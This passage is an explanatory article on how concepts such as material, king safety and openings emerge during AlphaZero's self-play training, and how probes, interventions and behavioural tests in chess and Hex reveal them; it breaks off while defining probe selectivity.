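# How Decision Circuits and Strategic Concepts Emerge During Reinforcement Learning

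## What changes inside an agent as it learns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a maze or a game of chess and receives a number that scores how things went, but it is never shown the right action. In modern systems the agent is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a description of the situation into a choice of action. The weights start out random, so at first the agent acts roughly at random. By the end of training, the same network may play chess better than any human with the help of a search procedure. Its weights must by then contain some structure that lets it pick out features of a position, weigh them and favour one move over the rest. Developmental interpretability studies when such structure forms, in what order, how abruptly, and what in the training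 determines its shape.

### The learning loop

The agent observes its situation and picks an action using its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward. An episode is one run of this process from start to finish, such as one game. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

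What remains is to turn rewards into changes of the weights. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of rules for this under the name REINFORCE. For a whole episode of $T$ steps, in Murphy's notation, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

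Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_k$ in situation $s_k$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises that probability fastest. $G_k$ is the reward the agent collected from step $k$ onwards, the discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards and later steps count for less, and $\eta$ scales the update. After each episode, the update shifts the weights to make each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the reward that came after it. If that reward was negative, the action becomes less likely.

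REINFORCE can reinforce any action that came before a reward, whether or not it helped. If a mouse in a maze walks in a circle and then finds the cheese, the circling becomes more likely too. It becomes less likely only over many episodes, because direct routes earn more. Practitioners reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from $G_k$, commonly the value function, which is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. An action then gains probability only if it turned out better than expected. Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points away from higher expected reward. But the gradient is a local direction, and following it does not guarantee the best policy overall, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out.

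A learner with a single weight shows the arithmetic. It chooses action 1 with probability $p$ and action 0 otherwise, and for such a unit Williams's rule reduces to

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, r\,(y - p)\,x$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $r$ the reward, $y$ the action taken (1 or 0) and $x$ the input, here always 1. Say that action 1 pays a reward of 1 and action 0 pays nothing. With $p = 0.2$, the weight rises by $0.8\alpha$ whenever the learner happens to choose action 1, and stays put otherwise, which makes an average of $0.16\alpha$ per trial. With $p = 0.001$ the average is about $0.001\alpha$, some 160 times less. The good action pays exactly as much as before. The learner hardly ever tries it, and so it hardly ever learns from it.

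In reinforcement learning generally, the agent's policy determines what data it sees next, whereas the labelled examples used in supervised learning are usually fixed before training starts. The policy gradient is an average over the situations that the current policy visits, and every update changes that average. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a small test of the consequences. An agent plays text puzzles in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. Normally the key is the default tool and works 80% of the time, while the hammer does nothing. In a changed version, the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt looks the same in both versions, so one failure with the key is weak evidence of a change, and an ideal reasoner would try the key twice before using the hammer. Whether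 reinforcement learning produces that switch depends on luck in the agent's own experience, and the number of successful groups of attempts predicts whether a training run learns the new action.

The REINFORCE formula has no terms for walls, kings or plans. If a network comes to represent such things, either weight changes that raised the reward happened to build the representation, or it formed as a by-product. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these networks comes from the second possibility.

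### How AlphaZero learns

Much of the evidence on how concepts form comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it by self-play, in which an agent plays against current or earlier versions of itself. Unlike REINFORCE, AlphaZero uses the network's outputs in a search that selects each move.

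1. The network receives a position and returns two outputs: a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$, its estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win).
2. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead procedure, explores possible continuations. At each step down the tree it favours moves that it has visited little so far, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with high values.
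3. The search returns its own move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, according to how often it visited each move. The program picks its move from these, and does the same for the other side.
4. When the game ends, the rules of chess supply the outcome $z$.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that $v$ moves towards $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ moves towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

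The fifth step minimises a loss, a number that is lower the better the network's predictions:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result. The second penalises giving low probability to moves that the search favoured, and the third keeps the weights small. Because the search looks ahead, it produces better move probabilities than the network's initial ones, and the network learns to produce similar probabilities without searching. This improvement makes the next search better.

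McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, retrained the chess version to watch it develop. They ran a million weight updates, each on 4,096 positions from a store of the latest million, and used 800 search simulations for every move. To keep the games varied, they added random noise to some of the network's move probabilities and chose the first thirty moves at random, in proportion to how strongly the search favored each move. Every 1,000 updates they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and switched to the newer network for generating games.

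During a game, AlphaZero uses both its network and a search to choose moves. Studies of its development mostly examine the network alone and treat the network's move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, as AlphaZero's policy. AlphaZero may still use a tactical idea that the network lacks, because the search can find it.

### Readable, used, located

A network turns input into output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers look for concepts in them. A concept is a property of a situation that matters for play and can be defined without reference to the network, such as a threatened king. Saying that an agent "has" a concept can mean any of three things, which people often conflate. The concept may be *readable*, meaning that an outsider can recover it from the activations. The agent may *use* it, meaning that its choices would differ if the concept did. Or researchers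 may have *located* a part of the network that turns the concept into an action. Only this last finding, which requires intervening on that part, justifies the term decision circuit.

The usual test for readability is a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations. McGrath and colleagues took positions from human games and computed the value of each concept with ordinary code, much of it from the chess engine Stockfish. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activations in one layer to those values:

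$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

For yes-or-no concepts, they converted the sum into a probability. One layer of the network holds 16,384 activations, and a probe with that many inputs can fit almost anything, so they penalised large probe weights and scored the probe on positions that were not used to fit it. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always answering with the average (or, for yes-or-no concepts, guessing), and 1 means perfect prediction. They repeated this for every layer and for many checkpoints. They used the same positions throughout, so a rise in the score could only come from a change in the network, not in the games AlphaZero was playing.

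A high probe score has to be compared with a baseline. McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board, because if a concept is just as readable there, the network has not made it easier to read. They also fitted probes to random numbers in place of a concept, to check that the method does not find patterns everywhere. A layer cannot add information that the board lacks, but it can put the board's information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. The network may represent it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read, or spread it over so many activations that the penalty on the probe's weights removes most of it.

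A probe's high score doesn't show that the agent uses the concept. In an invented example, an agent stands in a corridor with food at one end and a lamp that is red or green at random. Its network has two internal units. Unit A is +1 if the food is to the left and −1 if it is to the right. Unit B is +1 if the lamp is red and −1 if it is green. The agent steps left with probability $\sigma(4A + 0B)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe for the lamp's colour scores perfectly because it only has to copy unit B. But if an experimenter flips B from +1 to −1, the probability of stepping left doesn't change, whereas flipping A from +1 to −1 lowers it from 98% to 2%. A probe could read either concept from the network, but the agent uses only the side the food is on, which is stored in unit A.

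If the experimenter now tests the same agent only in corridors where a red lamp always hangs when the food is on the left, the agent walks left under every red lamp, and an onlooker might conclude that it follows the lamp. A probe for the side of the food could even rely on unit B. McGrath and colleagues warn that, in their own data too, the network may contain something that merely correlates with the human concept, and that a probe cannot distinguish the two.

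A causal intervention avoids this problem. The experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and observes the agent's action. One way to do this is to change the situation rather than the network itself. This is easy in the corridor, where one can repaint the lamp without moving the food. In chess it is often impossible, because changing one concept also changes others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack, where moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the situation can also show only that the agent uses a concept, not where in the network it does so.

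The alternative is to change the activations themselves, as with units A and B, and see whether later layers and the final action respond. This can locate a decision circuit, but the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, in which case a strange action may only mean that the experimenter disrupted the network. The evidence is therefore most convincing when the agent takes the specific action that would make sense if the concept had the new value. McGrath and colleagues discuss such experiments as a way to overcome the limits of probing, and their own probes establish only correlation.

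This distinction matters for studying development because a concept may become readable at one checkpoint and start to influence moves much later, or never. The answer to "When did the agent learn this?" can therefore differ for each of the three claims.

### What counts as a phase change

Learning curves in reinforcement learning often have long plateaus separated by rapid changes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, where they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on a small grid. On one plateau the mouse goes up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese is, and on the last it walks straight to the cheese. A phase is a stretch of training in which behaviour stays roughly constant. A phase change is a rapid move from one phase to the next, in behaviour, internal structure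 or both. It must have a plateau on either side and be short compared with those plateaus.

Whether a curve meets this standard depends partly on how researchers record it. If they save a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, any change that takes fewer updates than that looks like a jump. Averaging several training runs can hide jumps, because the average climbs smoothly if each run jumps at a different time.

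It also matters what the curve measures. The score is the easiest thing to plot but the least informative. Suppose a task gives a reward only if the agent gets twenty moves in a row right. If its accuracy per move improves steadily from 80% to 99%, its success rate rises from about 1% to about 82%, and most of that rise comes late, even though the policy never changed suddenly. The one-weight learner from the REINFORCE example shows a similar effect. Its weight changes at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, and the resulting change in $p$ is scaled by $p(1-p)$ again, so $p$ climbs more than 60,000 times faster at 0.5 than at 0.001. The curve stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, although the network has no internal structure to reorganise.

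A policy can also change abruptly while the score stays the same, for instance when an agent switches between two routes of equal length. Detecting this requires comparing the policies directly. Elliott and colleagues could do so because their grid has only 14,520 possible states. They made a table of the probability of every action in every state, measured its distance from the ideal pattern for each phase, and counted the agent as in a phase when that distance was below 15% of the maximum. Chess has far too many positions for a full table, so researchers have to use a sample of positions.

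Internal structure needs its own measurements, such as probe scores, the effects of interventions, or the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures a solution's complexity from the shape of the loss or regret surface around the weights. Regret is the gap between the expected return of the best available policy and that of the current one. In the mouse experiments, the LLC estimate rose sharply whenever the policy changed phase. During the last phase it gradually fell in every run, even though the mouse was already walking straight to the cheese and its policy and regret hardly changed.

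## When chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, and its loss does not reward playing like a person. Any human chess concepts in its network must have come from the game itself and from how the network trained on it. McGrath and colleagues chose to study AlphaZero for that reason. Most earlier networks with human-like concepts had learned from human-made data, and none of them outplayed people. The team, which included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, released a preprint in 2021 and a revised version in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. The two versions differ on when some concepts appear.

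### How to read a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues probed for 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and 116 that they coded themselves. The Stockfish concepts are broad judgements, such as mobility, king safety and the total score of a position, with separate versions for each side and each stage of the game. The team's own concepts are narrower, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen.

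For a numerical concept, they fitted the probe $g$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$ and $\mathbf{z}_n$ holds the activations of one layer. The second sum makes every nonzero weight costly, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The result is a sparse probe, one that reads the concept from a small share of the layer's activations. The team fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and scored it on 30,000 others.

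The score for a numerical concept is $r^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. For a yes-or-no concept, half of the positions are positive, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

A what-when-where plot shows these scores for one concept (the "what"). One axis is the training step (the "when"), the other is the layer (the "where"), and the height of the surface is the score of a probe fitted at that step and layer. Two edges of the plot serve as baselines, since layer 0 is the raw board and step 0 is a network with random weights. If training made the concept readable, the surface is low along both of these edges and high away from them.

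In many of the plots, the surface stays low everywhere until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises steeply over the first layers and levels off, typically by layer 10 of 20. Part of the slope comes from the network's design. Each block passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to follow a bishop's diagonal across the board. The team found that patterns tracking diagonal moves in layer 1 reached three squares at most. Threats from nearby pieces therefore become readable in earlier layers than threats from distant ones.

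### A concept that stays and a concept that fades

The total score from Stockfish, a hand-programmed chess engine, combines all its other evaluations of a position into one number. A probe predicts this score from a weighted sum of a small part of AlphaZero's activations. Its predictions are very poor early in training but start to improve substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, the probe accounts for most of the variation in the score, with $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Its accuracy levels off at 128,000 steps.

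Material is the value of the pieces on the board. A probe can read the number of pieces on each side from the raw board and from every layer at every checkpoint, because the input has a separate grid for each type of piece. The difference in material between the two sides becomes readable only with training, and more so in deeper layers. This difference is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a probe without a sparsity penalty could find it on the raw board. But that probe would need weights on nearly every square, which the penalty rules out. Training leads the network to store the difference in few enough activations for a sparse probe to read.

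Stockfish's own material score, in which a piece's value depends on the stage of the game, becomes harder to read from the network later in training. Past 100,000 steps, the probe's accuracy peaks in an early layer and drops in later ones. The same drop appears for Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalance (which compares the mix of pieces on each side, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight). This drop is poor evidence that the network has forgotten anything. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use the information and discard it or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Earlier analysts of AlphaZero's games had also argued that it values unequal trades differently from Stockfish. If so, the probe for material could do worse because the network's own valuation has moved away from Stockfish's formula.

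Simple concepts do not always appear first. A player has the bishop pair if both bishops are still on the board, which takes one line of code to check. Yet *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) points out that in the AlphaZero plots this concept is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers. Some concepts never become readable, and most of these concern pawns. One example is the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. Pawns are the most numerous pieces, so a sparse probe may be especially bad at reading concepts that involve them.

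The team trained AlphaZero again from different random weights and repeated the probing to check whether the timing was specific to one run. The new plots closely matched the originals.

### What predicts the value output

A readable concept need not affect the network's judgement of who is winning. To get closer to that question, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value output $v$ from the concepts themselves, without looking at the activations:

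$$\hat v=\tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}+b)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ lists the values of the concepts in a position, and $\tanh$ maps the sum into the range from −1 to +1, as the network does with its own value. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are fitted separately for each checkpoint. A large weight means the network's evaluation changes with that concept.

The first fit used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Chess books commonly value these pieces at 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. The fitted weights, divided by the weight for a pawn, settle close to these values after 128,000 steps, although nobody gave them to AlphaZero.

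The team then used six broad Stockfish concepts: material, space (safe squares behind one's own central pawns), mobility, king safety, threats and imbalance. They divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the *PNAS* version, McGrath and colleagues report averages over three training runs. At the start, no weight differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space become significant by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and don't grow substantially until 32,000 steps, when their probe scores also rise sharply. Imbalance gets a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon returns to about zero.

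The preprint describes the beginning of training differently, with material starting to matter at 16,000 steps and space emerging late. In both versions, material matters early, and king safety, threats and mobility become important from about 32,000 steps. The step at which a concept first appears depends on how small a weight one counts.

The result for imbalance is consistent with the probe results. A probe can read imbalance from early layers but not from the last layer before the network's outputs, as expected if the value output did not directly depend on it. Still, the regression describes the output, not the computation behind it. It also divides weight between concepts that tend to occur together, such as mobility and threats, so a rising weight on one may partly reflect the other.

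### The period of rapid change

The way the network opens the game changes at the same time as its concepts. White has twenty legal first moves, and for about 25,000 steps the network gives each roughly the same probability. Then two moves that human masters favour, 1. e4 (the king's pawn two squares forward) and 1. d4 (the queen's pawn), gain probability rapidly over about 30,000 steps. The rise of 1. e4 takes only about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run.

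Black's replies follow the same course. Four of the twenty replies to 1. e4 are standard in human play, and at the start they get 20% of the probability, as they would if moves were chosen at random. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their share grows to 80%. The network also favors some moves only temporarily. After 1. e4 e5, in which both sides advance the king's pawn, it raises the probability of White's 2. d4 and 2. ♘f3 (bringing out a knight), then drops 2. d4 almost as quickly and keeps 2. ♘f3.

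McGrath and colleagues put these dates in order. The network learns the importance of material mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and mobility gains weight in the same period. It learns basic openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps and refines that knowledge over hundreds of thousands more. They suggest that good openings give a tangible advantage only once the network understands enough about the value of the pieces. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the order of events. A direct test would delay the learning of material and check whether the network also learns openings later.

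The team ruled out the possibility that openings improve around step 25,000 because AlphaZero runs out of the random games it starts training on. Training gets through that initial store of a million positions in fewer than 250 steps. By step 25,000, the program had also replaced its game-generating network 25 times. The team expects the timing would change if the program replaced that network more or less often, so the 25,000-step figure is specific to this training setup and isn't a general fact about chess.

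McGrath and colleagues liken the episode to the "phase transition"-like shifts that other researchers have observed in language models. If a phase change must be short compared with the plateaus on either side, the evidence for one here is mixed. The move 1. e4 comes closest, with 25,000 flat steps followed by 10,000 steps of rapid growth. For the openings as a group, the change takes 35,000 steps, which is longer than the plateau before it, and is followed by slow refinement instead of a second plateau. Steady training can also produce a steep S-shaped curve in a move's probability, as it does for the one-weight learner.

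At 100,000 steps, the team cut the learning rate, which scales each weight update, to a tenth of its initial value. Several of the curves level off at around 128,000 steps, and some of that levelling may come from the smaller updates rather than from the network having finished learning.

### Kramnik's assessment of successive checkpoints

Before seeing any of the other results, Kramnik looked through games between checkpoints from a single training run, 100 for each pairing, and described how the stronger checkpoint differed from the weaker one.

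He found that AlphaZero has only a crude sense of material at 16,000 steps. It misjudges exchanges in complicated positions and loses games as a result. The 32,000-step checkpoint has a solid grasp of material and won all 100 games against the 16,000-step checkpoint. The main advance from 32,000 to 64,000 steps is in king safety. The 32,000-step checkpoint underestimates its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overrates its own attacks. It won one game, drew 20 and lost 79 against the 64,000-step checkpoint. The 128,000-step checkpoint is better still at judging which attacks will succeed. It sometimes accepts pieces sacrificed for an attack, defends, and wins with the extra material. Its published record against the 64,000-step checkpoint is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games.

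In both Kramnik's account and the value regression, AlphaZero learns about material before king safety and changes greatly between 16,000 and 64,000 training steps. The agreement is some evidence for these points because Kramnik worked from the games alone, though his account is still one expert's reading of one training run.

He also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics, meaning short sequences that win material or force checkmate, before positional play, whose benefits come many moves later. The team tested this with ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all of which Kramnik chose as equal for both sides. Pairs of checkpoints played 1,000 games from each set. The last column gives the estimated gap in Elo, the chess rating scale for playing strength.

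| Later v earlier checkpoint | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 steps | tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 steps | positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 steps | tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 steps | positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later checkpoint gains slightly more in the tactical openings. The differences are 22 and 29 Elo points, with standard errors of roughly 18 and 12 points even if all games were independent. Quiet openings also lead to more draws, which narrows the measured gap between two players regardless of what they have learned. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial.

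They do offer a mechanism for Kramnik's observation. Early in training, the network spreads probability over nearly all moves, so the search also has to cover many moves and cannot look far ahead. As the network learns to assign bad moves low probability, the search can look further ahead with the same amount of computation, and the benefits of positional play begin to show up in its results. On this account, the order in which AlphaZero acquires skills depends on both the network and the search, and an agent without search might acquire them in a different order.

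### AlphaZero's training and human history

People have recorded chess games since the fifteenth century, so researchers can check whether AlphaZero retraced human progress. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to compare the variety of first moves. Choosing evenly among all twenty possible first moves gives an entropy of $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits, and always playing the same move gives 0.

The entropy of AlphaZero's first move starts at 4.32 bits, equivalent to choosing among twenty equally likely moves. After a million training steps, it falls to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three training runs, equivalent to seven or eight moves. Human openings became more varied over time. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, the entropy is 0.33 bits, equivalent to little more than one move, because nearly everyone opened with 1. e4. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits at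 the top level, equivalent to between three and four moves.

The comparison is imperfect because the human records reflect the shared habits of fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's history begins with random play. AlphaZero also learns from games with added noise, so it keeps some probability on every first move. This probably makes its final entropy higher than its evaluations of the moves would justify.

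AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez opening differed between training runs. The opening begins 1. e4 e5 2. ♘f3 ♘c6 3. ♗b5, and Black's two main replies are 3... a6 and 3... ♘f6, known as the Berlin defence. Human experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse, but Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many now consider the two replies equally good. Of four AlphaZero runs, two gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7% and put over 85% on 3... a6. In the run the team describes most closely, the network adopted the Berlin at around 100,000 steps, soon after it had mastered the basics.

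Each run settled firmly on one of the two replies, although an ideal player would have no reason to prefer either if they are equal. Self-play probably reinforces small early differences, because the network trains on games shaped by its own move choices. The broad timing of the concepts is similar from run to run, even though the choice between equally good moves varies.

### What the probes can miss

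Probes show only correlation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a concurrent study of the board game Hex, added behavioural tests to link concepts to what the agent does. The AlphaZero study has other limits that affect its estimates of when concepts appear.

The plots could date a concept too late because all the positions come from human games. At 1,000 steps, the network has trained on near-random games, which contain few positions like these. A concept could be readable in the positions that the early network produces before it is readable in those from human games.

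The sparse probe can also understate how much information the network contains. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that marks the square of any queen open to capture. Queens stand on some squares far more often than on others, so a sparse probe puts weight on the common squares and ignores the rest. It therefore scores below 1 even though the network has all the information. Similarly, a probe predicts Stockfish's threat score poorly, though it predicts specific threats well, such as a possible capture of the queen or a mate in one move. They suggest that the network may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or may spread the information over too many activations for a sparse probe to capture.

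A probe's errors can be informative. In the fully trained network, the team examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because the engine automatically searches further during exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the next capture into account. (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies how such networks look ahead, using the open engine Leela.) Some of what the human concept fails to capture is therefore real knowledge, and with $r^2 = 0.75$ there may be more.

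The most serious limitation is that people chose the concepts. Most probe scores stop rising halfway through the network, which leaves the role of the remaining ten layers largely unexplained. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations down into a few recurring patterns without needing a list of concepts. They extracted 36 patterns per layer. Some were easy to interpret, such as a count of how many opposing pieces can move to each square, but they could not explain most of those in the later layers. The study therefore shows when familiar concepts appear, but little about what else AlphaZero learned. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* addresses this problem by searching the network for concepts outside human knowledge.

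### Replications and later work

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's network, so outside researchers could not repeat the study on it. The nearest substitute is Leela Chess Zero, an open project in which volunteers donate computing power to train networks the way AlphaZero was trained. One family of its networks has the same architecture as AlphaZero, and the project publishes checkpoints from training. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) probed 12 of these checkpoints for eight yes-or-no concepts, with random labels as a control.

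Hammersborg and Strümke report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero plots. Leela first develops a strong representation of whether it is in check, and soon afterwards of threats to its own queen and its opponent's. Concepts about pawns are easier to read from earlier layers. They judged the similarity from the plots and did not measure it with a statistic. Because the number of games between Leela's checkpoints varied, they could not match the checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps. The replication supports the general pattern of development, but it cannot confirm that 32,000 steps is a turning point.

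In earlier work, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022), the same researchers trained agents by self-play on small-board chess variants. They probed positions from the agents' own games because no archive of human games exists for these variants. On a board of 4 by 5 squares, the agent trained for 100 rounds of 250 games each. Probes could detect a material advantage first, then a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds and an available checkmate after about 50.

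Hammersborg and Strümke explain why material becomes important early in training. At first an agent delivers checkmate only by accident, and the side with more pieces does so more often, so material predicts the winner well long before subtler features do. The same reasoning would explain the order in which concepts gain importance in AlphaZero's value output, where king safety matters more once opponents can mount a real attack, but nobody has tested it there.

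Two other results from the small boards are reasons to be careful with any single plot. The 4-by-5 agent learned to draw almost every game against itself, which is the correct result according to a complete search of the game. Yet a probe for whether it was in check scored poorly throughout training. An agent can evidently play very well without representing a basic human concept in a form that a linear probe can read. On a 6-by-6 board, probes could read a material advantage and an available checkmate before the agent had any training, so probing only the finished agent would wrongly suggest that training produced both concepts. The larger network has connections that carry the board forward from layer to layer, and these probably preserve enough information for the probes.

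*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) notes that researchers have also applied concept probes to Stockfish's own network. Most of the newer work examines networks that have already been trained. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) analyses a recent Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracks the 93 Stockfish concepts across the layers of a trained chess network and finds that most fluctuate in the early layers and hold steady between layers 6 and 10.

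Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network with 270 million weights. Their probes recognised concepts such as a well-placed knight with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deep ones. Stockfish's material score similarly becomes harder to recover from AlphaZero's later layers. When they tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probes had learned only from standard chess, which may partly explain the drop. Either way, the drop shows how easily a probe can pick up something that accompanies a concept in familiar positions.

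The Maia networks imitate human players and take a skill rating as an input, so researchers can vary their playing strength without further training. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 board concepts, some modelled on those of McGrath and colleagues, to study how one Maia network changes with this rating. Litman raised the rating in another from 700 to 2500 and removed parts of the network one at a time. The parts that mattered for a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper at the highest setting. These differences do not show learning, because the weights never change. A trained network that imitates a beginner may work quite differently from a network early in its training.

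*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a network through training. In an example position, the network first learns to move its own pieces and later settles on the right one. Across many positions, it first learns to produce one legal move and then to recognise all of them. It learns both earlier in familiar positions than in unusual ones. Most of the change comes at the beginning of training. However, these are stages in learning the rules, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced strategic concepts through the checkpoints of a self-play chess engine.

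## Whether the agent uses what it represents: tests in Hex and Go

Probes of AlphaZero's chess network can show when a concept becomes readable, but not whether the program uses it to choose moves. Lovering, Forde and colleagues at Brown University tested this in the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). At successive checkpoints, they probed an AlphaZero agent for Hex concepts and gave it positions that it could win only by playing the move a concept calls for. They could then compare when a concept became readable with when the agent began to play accordingly.

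### Hex and its concepts

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to join one pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain of pieces, and White tries to join the other pair. There are no captures or draws, and with perfect play the first player, Black, always wins. People usually offset this advantage with the "pie rule", which lets the second player take over the opening move.

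Hex suits this kind of test because many of its patterns have provable consequences, whereas king safety in chess is a matter of judgement. Two Hex pieces are *virtually connected* if their owner can join them whatever the opponent does. The simplest case is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner joins the pieces by filling the other.

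The team took nine concepts from guides to the game.

| Group | Concepts | Meaning for play |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | The owner can join pieces inside the board in more than one way |
| Edge | edge template | The owner can join a piece to an edge whatever the opponent does |
| Ladder | bottleneck, escape | One player pushes along an edge while the other blocks every step |
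| Negative | dead cells, captured cells | Filling the cell is pointless |

In a bottleneck, the blocking player wins because the blocks form a chain across the board. An escape is a piece the attacker already has in the ladder's path. By connecting to it, the attacker threatens to finish in two places at once, and the defender can block only one. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell is one that a player can make dead by answering any intrusion.

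The team also classified a concept as short-term if using it is enough to win the game, and long-term otherwise. A bridge whose two pieces already connect to Black's edges is short-term, since completing it wins. The same bridge in the middle of an open board is long-term, because it only helps Black later.

The agent came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for which Jones trained Hex programs using AlphaZero's method, without the pie rule. It plays on a 9-by-9 board with a network of eight layers, each 512 units wide, and its search examines a tree of 64 positions. Playing Black, it won 92% of games against MoHex, an established Hex program, whereas a perfect player would have won all of them.

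Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, Jones's has no board geometry built into its architecture, so it has to learn from play which cells touch.

### Probes with a shuffled board as control

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards, some with the concept and some without. They fitted a linear probe on about 2,000 of these and scored it on the other 500. They did this with three random seeds, for each layer and each checkpoint. (The paper's main text gives 21 checkpoints, its supplement 20.)

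A probe can do well on such boards without any help from what the network has learned. The activations carry a good deal of the raw position, and a probe may simply memorise which sets of cells tend to be filled together. To measure this, the team made a second version of the boards by moving every cell to a random new place, with the same rearrangement on every board. A bridge then becomes a few cells scattered across the board. The information is all still there, and a probe can memorise the scattered pattern as well as the original, but the pattern no longer means anything in Hex. The difference between the two accuracies is the concept's *selectivity*:

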